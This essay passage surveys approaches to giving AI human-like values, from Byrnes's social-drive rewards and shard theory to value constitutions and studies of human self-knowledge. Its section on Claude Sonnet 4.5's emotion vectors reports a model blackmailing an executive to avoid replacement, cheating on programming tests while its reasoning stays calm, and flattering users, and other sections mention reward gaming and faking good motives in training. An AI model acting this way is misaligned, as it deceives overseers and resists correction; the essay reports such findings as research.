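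Byrnes illustrates the difference with an all-powerful being called Omega, who makes him a series of offers that nobody else will ever know about. At first he can save 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in an alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, the offer is a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of peaceful aliens. A machine with a behaviorist reward would gradually learn to accept such offers after benefiting from many small secret wrongs. Byrnes would refuse because he would have to live with the thought of what he had done, which is a personal consequence even if nobody else finds out.

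Building this into an AI would require a program that reads some of the AI's thoughts and feeds the result into its reward. *Reward Function Design* describes the brain's method as a rudimentary form of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. But an agent can game this kind of reward too, by thinking about something else. In the formula, a friend's pain subtracts 4 points, and the agent can remove that penalty either by curing the pain or by forgetting about the friend.

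People often avoid paying attention to others' suffering. *Social drives 1* says we need to explain why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Byrnes's answer is that people do so partly because they take pride in being compassionate, partly because anxiety makes it hard to look away, and partly because they have other drives, such as love. An assistant with Sympathy Reward but none of these might stop asking Maya how she slept.

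### What to copy and what to leave out

Byrnes wants to copy only some human drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he proposes leaving out the two rewards aimed at enemies, and says an AI should probably also do without teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking. He wants it to care about people specifically, and to treat animals well to the extent that people want this.

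He lists three things the AI would need:

- Its concepts of human emotions would need labels that the reward function can read. Programmers might find these concepts by inspecting a network that has watched a lot of video, or the AI might have emotions of its own and recognise the same ones in people.
- It would need to pay attention to people and think about what they feel.
- Those thoughts would need to trigger rewards like sympathy and approval, first while it watched videos and later in conversation. Developers could choose whose approval it wanted, which the parents of teenagers can't do.

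The hardest part is controlling what the AI takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways a man named Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends may admire connoisseurs, which makes him want to be one. Or Bob may love wine, so he comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes trusts the first route less. An AI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest is what immediately gets the approval.

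Byrnes would therefore start with a love of the subject. An AI that hated being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it, even with people who didn't want to hear it. He calls such an AI a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits that it resembles him. It would study the dangers of advanced AI and discuss the options with people. This is his favourite plan, although he writes that he hates it and expects it to fail.

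The *Notes* also leave a dilemma unsolved. Suppose developers label examples of honest and dishonest behaviour and use the labels to shape what the AI wants. If they keep labelling indefinitely, the AI will eventually find situations in which the labels are wrong. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until what it learned from the labels no longer means what it used to.

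Byrnes published his sketch of the brain circuit in 2024, but by his own account, applying the theory has been slow. In his review of 2025, he compares that year's attempt to use it for AI safety to wading through waist-deep mud. In his 4 December review, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) keeps the threat model he has had since 2019, with minor updates. He still expects the main danger to come from a learning algorithm like the human cortex's, which he considers different from language models and more powerful.

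The proposal is for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that it matters for language models too, since developers already train them with complicated rewards, such as another model's judgments based on a written set of principles. The reader added that most alignment research tests how existing rewards work, and few people try different ones. In the same discussion, Byrnes says that people disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all, and that much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define the term. His circuit is a hypothesis that he says needs much more experimental data.

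### Maternal and mammalian instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made a simpler suggestion at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said developers should give AI maternal instincts. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and this works because the mother can't bear the baby's crying and wants it to do well. He said he didn't know how to build such instincts into AI.

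In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggest that human values combine emotional systems that people share with other mammals, human reasoning, and thousands of years of culture. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven basic emotional systems, including care, play, fear and rage. Sarma and Hay think an AI could use these systems as a starting assumption when it infers people's values from behaviour, without necessarily having the systems itself. This would help because many different rewards can explain the same choices. An assistant that assumed Maya needs company and play would have fewer explanations of her evenings to consider.

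Hinton's proposal goes further, because his AI would have the instinct itself. It is also less specific than it sounds. A mother usually cares for her own children, and in many species mothers abandon or kill their young when food is short. Developers would have to make an AI treat billions of unrelated adults as its children, even when this was to its own disadvantage. Those adults might not want to be treated as children. A good mother takes the phone away from a small child at bedtime, but Maya may not want an assistant that feels entitled to do the same to her.

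### How far human kindness supports the plan

The strongest evidence for copying human drives is that kind people exist. The brain's reward system, whatever it is, has produced people who help strangers and keep promises even when nobody would know if they broke them. No hand-written reward has a comparable record. But people with the same drives have also enslaved others and committed genocide.

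Byrnes's account explains how this happens. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail, all of which fit the formula. People may not think about the victim, or may see only a deformity or an automaton, so the circuit doesn't register a person. They may see the victim as an enemy, which reverses the sign of s, or as unimportant, which shrinks a. Or they may persuade themselves that the victim is doing fine, which raises v. Sympathy for a suffering person is unpleasant, so people also have a motive to avoid it in these ways.

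If developers left out the enemy setting, they would prevent only one of the five. An AI might also sympathize with the wrong things, such as worrying about the welfare of teddy bears and giving them resources it could have used to help people.

Byrnes says he has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood the world, themselves and other people perfectly well but seemed to lack some of the usual social instincts. Intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee kindness, and a developer who copied only the parts of the brain needed for intelligence should expect something like a sociopath. Byrnes sees this as a reason to study the social drives. It also shows that normal human variation includes people nobody would want in charge.

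Power is another problem. People depend on each other and can usually catch and shame a cheat, but a very capable AI might not have to worry about that. The *Notes* present a dialogue on this between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks that honesty depends on at least a faint fear of getting caught, and that power corrupts people who lack this fear. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. The optimist also points out that Byrnes himself dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is happy to annoy people when he thinks he is right, which suggests that he cares more about being honest than about being liked. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way. One politician and one man's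 introspection are weak evidence for this, and neither man had anything like the power that the pessimist has in mind.

The pessimist also worries that the AI's wish for a happier world will gradually weaken its respect for norms. The AI might follow every social norm while slowly shifting the norms towards putting everyone on drugs. The optimist answers that the AI would maximise bliss if its sympathy were very strong and ignore people's feelings if it were very weak, so some strength in between should make the AI care about feelings without overriding everything else. That is plausible, but the right range may be small. In the thirst experiment by Singh and colleagues, only a narrow range of penalties for thirst beat the best reward that ignored it. They found that range by testing thousands of settings on a simple creature, and nobody could safely run that many trials with a powerful AI.

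### Evolution or a single lifetime

Human evolution is also the basis of a well-known argument that training can't be trusted to produce the intended goal. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, illustrates misalignment with Agent Smith from *The Matrix*, a program that has developed its own desires and hates the job it was designed for. People have similarly drifted from what selection favoured. If optimising minds has this effect, developers who train an AI to be helpful may also get one that wants other things.

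Shard theory rejects the comparison. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who set it out in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), point out that genes can't put a wish for descendants directly into the cortex, for the same reason they can't put the concept of a friend there. They can only set up the brain's rewards and methods of learning. People's values form during their lives. For example, a baby tastes juice, the taste brings a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. This creates a small influence on behaviour that becomes active when juice is around. Pope and Turner call such influences shards and think a person's values consist of many of them.

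On this view, reproductive fitness was never the reward people learned from, so it isn't surprising that they don't pursue it. Developers who want to know what a trained AI will value should look at how rewards shape values within a person. This process has happened billions of times with a fairly reliable result, since most people grow up caring about somebody. People also don't usually become obsessed with reward itself. Someone who knows a drug would feel wonderful may avoid it because of what they already care about.

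The reply answers the simplest version of the argument from evolution, but it doesn't apply to everything in this area. Researchers who run an automated search for reward functions are in the same position as natural selection, and should expect agents that care about the reward and not about the fitness measure. Reward also shapes values imperfectly within a lifetime. For example, the baby who was rewarded for sweetness may grow up to love a particular café.

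Byrnes agrees that the lifetime is what matters, but he expects early lessons to have less lasting effects. According to *Social drives 1*, the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. If he is right, an AI that learned kindness early would lose it unless its reward function kept supporting it. If Pope and Turner are right, the AI could protect a well-established value by avoiding experiences that would weaken it, like the person who never tries the drug. People sometimes lose values that are no longer rewarded, and sometimes protect their values by avoiding such experiences.

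### Whether evolved values deserve trust

If developers gave an AI the better human drives, it would share values that people have because those values helped their ancestors reproduce. Philosophers use the term "evolutionary debunking" for the argument that this origin casts doubt on the values. If selection would have given people the same moral feelings whether or not they were correct, having those feelings is poor evidence that they are correct.

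Michael Dale and Bradford Saad apply the debunking argument to AI in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024). They argue that it makes even the aim of alignment harder to state, since the values people have may not be the ones an AI should follow. It also limits what counts as a good solution and makes one harder to put into practice. An AI that reasoned well might come across the argument on its own and begin to doubt the values it had received.

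The argument is hard to limit to particular values. Evolution can explain both compassion and spite, so a general version would discredit both and leave an AI with very little to guide it. A selective version would discredit only some values, but someone has to choose which, and Byrnes's decision to leave out spite already relies on moral feelings that his theory traces to sympathy and approval. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which several views about values each get a share of the influence.

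Spite is an easy case because few people would defend it. Parents' preference for their own children is a harder one. Its evolutionary origin is at least as clear, and it conflicts with the idea that everyone's welfare matters equally. But if Maya had a daughter, she would probably be horrified by an assistant that advised her to care no more about the girl than about a stranger's child.

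## Teaching values in words, without a theory of feelings

Most people would know not to give Maya that advice, and they could explain why without a theory of where parental love comes from. Some researchers think an AI could likewise learn to treat people well from what people say and write, even if nobody ever settles what values are.

### Friends who can't define their values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in a discussion with Worley, who hopes to find human values in the brain's valence signals. Shah agreed that people, including him and his friends, are confused about what human values are, but he still considers his friends more or less aligned with him. He thought it would be broadly fine if AI systems were like his friends but superintelligent.

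Worley answered that friends are safe because they can't do very much, and that a friend who became ten times as intelligent would probably do more harm than good. Small misunderstandings would then have large effects, as they do with well-meaning dictators. Shah asked whether Worley would therefore want to make friends less intelligent. Worley accepted that people would be safer from themselves if they were all less intelligent, and pointed out that one chimpanzee wanting a lot of bananas doesn't put chimpanzees at risk of extinction. The answer is consistent, but it counts against any very capable agent whose values are slightly wrong, including one built on a slightly mistaken theory of valence.

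Shah's analogy is also weaker because an AI may lack the social drives that human friends have. He trusts his friends partly because he knows how people work in general, and he would want similar knowledge about an AI, such as what its training rewards and how it answers hypothetical questions while it is still simple enough to understand. But an AI without human social drives, like the sociopaths Byrnes describes, could talk like a friend without caring about the person it is talking to.

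### Safe motives that aren't human

An AI might not need to care about people as a friend does to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives, which earn reward in training but lead to catastrophe once the AIs are more powerful. Carlsmith agrees that such drives would be a serious problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could. Even a human-like motive with a small flaw could be disastrous in that kind of AI. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions in safe ways, and that this goal leaves more room for error.

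Above all, such an AI must turn down chances to go rogue. Maya's assistant wouldn't have to share her hopes for her life, but it would have to refuse every chance to sedate her. It could refuse for a reason no person would have, such as an aversion to any medicine that isn't on a list. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Programs that classify pictures are reliable enough for many practical uses, even though they make mistakes no human would make when someone alters a picture to fool them.

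Carlsmith admits that the argument leaves several dangers. If an AI also has a long-term goal, it may look for the closest method that its refusals don't rule out. An assistant that wanted Maya to sleep more but would never sedate her might cut off her internet at ten. An AI could also fake good motives during training. Strange motives make it harder to predict what the AI will do in a new situation, and developers may not be able to repeat the first serious test. His optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help make the next generation safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people.

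### Norms for a role

"Follow instructions in safe ways" still needs filling in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would fill it in with the standards that people expect of someone in a particular role. They reject what they call the preferentist approach, a cluster of four ideas:

- People act more or less so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
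- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
- An AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Against the first, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. Someone may turn down a job because leaving a colleague would be disloyal. A numerical score for the job would not record that reason, which the person would also apply to quite different choices. Some values also can't be measured on a common scale, so there may be no single number for a reward model to learn. And a theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, because someone can pursue a cruel aim with perfect consistency.

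The third idea is hard to apply when preferences change or depend on the situation, as Maya's do between breakfast and midnight. A good human assistant would remind her of her plan if she had asked for that, leave the phone alone if she hadn't, and say nothing about it to her employer, without trying to work out which Maya is the real one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards of this kind, which would differ between a general assistant and a tutor. The people affected would negotiate the standards, so that people with different values could still agree on how a given system should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade everything off on one scale.

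The paper covers a lot of ground, and its arguments are deliberately brief. It also leaves part of the difficulty in place, since people disagree about what a good assistant does and someone still has to find out what they think. But the habit it criticises is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. They started from four influential papers and collected work that cited them. One of the four was Christiano and colleagues' paper on learning from comparisons, so the sample probably leans towards preferences more than the field as a whole.

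### Asking people which value is wiser

One way to get standards from people is to interview them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to do this. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be intimate and to be open at the right time. Only intimacy is a value in this sense, because it expresses what the person cares about in the friendship.

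Participants first read a question that someone might put to an AI, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot then asks what the AI should pay attention to in answering, and each participant's response becomes a "values card". One card might describe helping the girl make her own choice without pushing any agenda, and another might describe helping her find people with more life experience to talk to. These values are more specific than "freedom" or "tradition", and a supporter of either political side could accept both. Finally, participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation. Each judgement becomes an arrow from one card to another, and together the arrows form a "moral graph" that shows which values people consider wisest.

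Klingefjord and colleagues tested this process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Most participants (89.1%) felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top of the graph, although nobody had marked those people as experts.

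That much agreement on abortion is striking, but it may come partly from the form of the question, since people who disagree about the law can still agree on how to talk to a worried girl. Such agreement is useful for an assistant, which mostly talks to people, but less useful for an AI that has to make decisions. Klingefjord and colleagues also left the training of a model for later work, so they showed that people accept the graph as a target, but not that a model trained on it would behave well.

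### Learning principles from people's reasons

People who compare answers for RLHF sometimes write down why they preferred one. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) shows how much these reasons can add. In one case from its data, a user announces, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two chatbots politely ask for clarification. The annotator prefers the second answer because the first sounds snarky in asking the user to rephrase the problem in English. The second answer is also longer and repeats the two odd words, so an observer who saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail.

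Bell and colleagues turn such reasons into a constitution, a list of written principles for an AI model to follow. They also use a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. They need both sources because people comparing a chatbot's answers rarely mention a principle that it already obeys. If the chatbot never gives out private information, nobody will mention privacy as a reason for preferring one answer over another.

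A language model first rewrites each reason or survey answer as one or more general principles. Another program converts the principles into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups them. The grouping for survey answers is meant to keep minority views from being merged into larger groups. A language model then summarises the most central principles in each group, and the method keeps the summaries that score best. It scores those from comparisons by how well they predict people's choices, and those from the survey by how central they are among all the survey principles.

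People preferred the resulting constitution, both for themselves and for general use, to one that an earlier method had inferred from comparisons alone. They also found it more coherent and more morally grounded. But the new constitution drew on the survey as well as on the reasons, so the survey's statements about safety and fairness, which are easy to approve of, may account for much of its advantage. When Bell and colleagues trained a model on each constitution, the two models scored about the same on standard tests, but the one trained on the new constitution emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more in its answers.

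### From a written principle to behaviour

Anyone can read a constitution and object to a line in it, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers in a reward model. But a constitution can also be too vague to settle anything. An earlier project let the public propose and vote on principles, and the suggestions that won support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Klingefjord and colleagues point out that several such principles may apply to the same answer, with nothing to show which takes priority.

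Developers can try to fix this by also training a model on explanations of the principles. Sotala's example of landowners and aeroplanes shows why that might work, since only someone who knew the old rule's purpose could tell how to change it. Maya's assistant can't tell from "respect the user's choices" alone whether to respect her choice at breakfast or her choice at midnight. If it also learned the explanation that people should be able to run their own lives, it could at least infer that it should ask her, at a calm moment, which one she wants it to act on.

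Experiments can test whether training carries over to new cases in the way its wording suggests. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how this affected the other values. They used two training methods, one with pairs of better and worse answers and one with only good examples. They tested the models on 11,188 invented situations in which two values recommend different actions.

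Suppose that *a* is how strongly a model sides with honesty in such conflicts, from 0 to 1, and that *a′* is the same score after training on kindness. The effect of kindness on honesty is then

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so training on kindness has closed a quarter of the gap to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives −0.15 / 0.6 = −0.25.

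Liu and colleagues then asked what predicts these effects. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the values did much better, at 0.45. No similarity measure could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effect of kindness on honesty can differ from the effect of honesty on kindness.

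This is a problem for anyone who writes a constitution expecting related words to have related effects. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which training a model to be more empathetic made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. But Liu and colleagues trained their own models on examples of values in action, so their result is weak evidence about training on explanations. They do cite several studies in which training on large sets of specially written text before the usual fine-tuning made models more robustly aligned. Their own models were also fairly small, and a larger one might connect a principle's wording to its consequences more reliably.

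### Values as part of a language

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks human values are mainly concepts that people pick up from their culture, largely through language. If so, there is reason to expect that text can convey values. In this view, the cortex learns these concepts by predicting what a person will hear and see next, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. A child hears "fair", "selfish" and "brave" thousands of times, applied to particular people and things they did, and comes to see actions in those terms.

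On this account, hunger and pain control behaviour when they are strong, but someone who is fed and safe gets few clear signals from inborn rewards. The brain then relies on a learned sense of what a person should do in the situation. It can make a plan that fits "being a good friend" just as it can finish a sentence in a particular style. Such concepts also become rewarding in themselves, because people praise a child who shares and scold one who doesn't.

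Feelings spread between concepts that often occur together. If someone likes one policy and keeps hearing about a second alongside it, the second starts to feel right too, even if the two have no logical connection. Millidge uses this to explain propaganda and why unrelated political opinions are often held together. Millidge's account would also explain why people often act against their stated values, since old habits and inborn rewards still influence behavior alongside the concepts.

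If Millidge is right, a model trained on human writing should form similar concepts without a theory of feelings to guide it. It might even follow the values people profess better than people do, because nobody has to give it the inborn drives that so often conflict with those values. Millidge admits that the account is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. On this account, getting the concepts into a model is the easiest step, and developers still have to make the model act on them and keep doing so under pressure.

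Byrnes would agree about which part is hard, but he traces the appeal of justice to inborn social drives. Sociopaths are a problem for Millidge's view, because they grow up with the same language and praise as everyone else. Millidge could answer that developers control an AI's rewards far more closely than any parent controls a child's, but this would help only if the developers knew which rewards to give.

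### What one model learned about emotion from text

A study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 offers some direct evidence of what a model learns from text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) begins with the fact that such a model first learns to predict human writing. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so the model predicts better if it can represent anger. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant, and it may use what it learned about people to do so. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor.

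To find these representations, the researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them a direction in the model's activity, or "vector", for each emotion.

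The vectors respond to meaning as well as to words. When a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain and only the dose changes, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level. The main way the vectors differ also correlates with how pleasant people rate the emotions (0.81). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since simpler programs that process text might show the same pattern.

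They then added vectors to the model's internal activations, a technique called steering. In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been choosing an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% of the time after the second.

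Two further tests involved bad behaviour. In the first, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the second, it has to write a program that sums a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating. It can cheat because the test lists follow a simple pattern.

| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the programming task |
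|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an early version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly increased. In some of these cases, the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, giving a reader no hint of what was driving the cheating. Pleasantness alone doesn't explain the results, since steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. The pleasant vectors weren't always good for users either. Steering towards "loving" made the model more inclined to flatter people and go along with their delusions, and steering away from it made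 the model harsher.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they don't show that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even that name overstates the resemblance to emotions. Fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and Goldenberg and Gross see no such reorganisation in the model. They also note that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so a stable "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what the word means than like fear itself. Sofroniew and colleagues' results partly support this view, since the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words and apply equally to the assistant, the user and characters in a story.

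The dispute over the name matters less for value learning, because on either reading the model learned from text what desperate people tend to do, and this knowledge changes what it does. That supports Millidge's view that writing contains a great deal of information about human motives. It also weakens the hope that an AI will take on only the values people recommend, because the model seems to have also learned how people behave at their worst. Anthropic suggests choosing training text with more examples of people who stay composed and kind under pressure.

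### What people leave out

The main objection to this approach is that text records only what people are able and willing to say. Maya could write that she values sleep but not why she picks up the phone, and people's explanations of their own choices are often wrong. Other people keep quiet about envy or loneliness because they are ashamed. A model trained on this text might learn the values people profess instead of the ones they hold.

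People reveal more than they mean to. Someone may complain in a diary about a broken dishwasher and a late call from the office, then mention that the house finally went quiet at eleven. Most readers would guess that the writer longs for time alone, though the writer never says so. A couple quarrelling about whose turn it is to cook may really be arguing about who gets thanked. Novelists build characters out of motives that the characters deny. A model will predict the next line of such a text better if it infers what the writer left out.

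Sofroniew and colleagues provide weak evidence that models can detect hidden emotions in real dialogue. They built dialogues in which a character hides an emotion, and trained a classifier to identify it from the model's internal activity. With 15 possible emotions, the classifier was right 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little recognisable emotional content, so it may have learned quirks of the constructed dialogues.

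Fiction is also weak evidence because a novelist's characters do what the novelist thinks people do. If many writers share a false theory of motives, it will look like a fact about people. And even if the assistant understood diaries perfectly, it would know about people in general, but it has to help Maya in particular. If many people have written that they stay up late because it's the only time they have to themselves, the assistant could ask Maya whether that is her reason too. She might recognise a reason she had never put into words, or she might agree because it sounds plausible.

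## How much people can report about what moves them

Suppose the assistant suggests to Maya that she may be staying up to have time alone, and she agrees. Her answer is useful only if she can tell whether this is true. She might be wrong about why she picks up the phone, about how she feels while she scrolls, or about what she values. The assistant mainly needs to know what she values, but most of the famous experiments on self-knowledge test whether people know why they did something.

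### Mistakes about causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two surveys in which passers-by judged the quality of clothes. In one, 378 people compared four nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of stockings, and they chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it.

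In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer ("Tide", in this case) from 10% to 20%. Students who said "Tide" explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half would have said "Tide" anyway, but the researchers couldn't tell which ones.

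People also said they were influenced by things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The students found the passage equally moving with or without it, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the passage's effect. In a similar test, a power saw ran in the hall while students watched a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one.

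Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who are asked for a reason guess, using general ideas about what usually causes what, rather than observing their own thinking. The best evidence comes from the students whose copies lacked the description of the crib. They predicted how it would have affected them, and their predictions closely matched the reports of those who had read it. If people who never had an experience give the same account of its effects as people who did, the account probably doesn't come from the experience. Under this theory, people can still be right, but only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

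Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They asked for reasons only afterwards, so the experiments don't rule out that people could observe the processes that influence them if they were trained or asked at a better time.

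A patient known as P.S., whom Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied in the 1970s, gave a vivid example of an invented reason. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow, which the left half hadn't seen, but P.S. explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Few people have had this operation, and P.S. lacked information that a healthy person would have had. Still, he had no sense that he was guessing, and healthy people who invent reasons might not either.

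### Defending a choice they didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to get healthy people to give false explanations for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 cases, the experimenter secretly gave them the one they had rejected.

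People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Counting every later sign of detection, they noticed at most 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice. The reasons people gave for the wrong face were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few described the face they had originally chosen, for example by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) found it again with 80 more people.

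Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out a simpler explanation, that people noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) makes this less certain. The researchers ran the test on a computer with eight swaps per person, first with colour photographs and then with faces. They measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end they explained the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pictures.

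With the colour photographs, people mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time, but including those they identified later raises the figure to 92%. Ten of the 41 people said nothing during the test, yet later correctly identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Pupil measurements also support the idea that people noticed swaps they didn't mention, since on average their pupils widened at these as well as at the swaps they did mention.

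The results for faces are less clear. People never identified 26% of those swaps, and each person wrongly said that nearly two unswapped pictures had been swapped, on average. A wrong picture on a screen may also look like a computer fault, while it seems impossible for a card that someone has just picked up to have changed. So Grassi and colleagues haven't shown that people in the original experiment noticed the swaps, but failing to mention a swap is poor evidence that someone didn't notice it.

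Eight of the ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. This creates a different problem for AI developers, because a paid annotator who clicks on the wrong chatbot answer and then has to justify it might also knowingly write a false reason.

Asking people how they made a choice, rather than why, may get better answers. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the card trick with 30 people in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013). For one of each person's three swaps, an interviewer first put the photograph face down and spent around half an hour helping the person relive the choice. The interviewer asked what they had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided, but never why they had chosen the face. People detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview and 33% without one.

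| Test | Mentioned at once | Including later detection |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards (2005) | 13% | At most 26% |
| Faces on cards, no guided interview (2013) | 10% | 33% |
| Faces on cards, after a guided interview (2013) | 32% | 80% |
| Colour photographs on a computer (2025) | 56% | 92% |
| Faces on a computer (2025) | 60% | 72% |

The interviewer in the guided condition knew which photographs were swapped and could have given this away, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. Memory could also explain the result, since someone who has spent half an hour recalling a face will probably recognise that a different one is wrong, whether or not they have described their reasons correctly. Similarly, missing a swap shows that a person has lost track of which face they picked, but not that the reasons they give for their real choices are invented.

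### When people explain themselves well

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks reviewed the evidence that people decide for reasons they can't report, and found little of it convincing. They argue that for a fair test, researchers must ask people about the information they actually used, soon after the choice, with good memory cues and no pressure to give a particular answer.

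Newell and Shanks think the stockings experiment fails this test. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and follows the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one". If all four pairs are identical, the shopper will always choose the right-most. The shopper compared quality, so the shopper is right to give quality as the reason and to deny caring about position. Newell and Shanks compare the experimenters' question to asking someone who viewed flats from Monday to Thursday, and took the last one, whether the day of the week influenced the choice.

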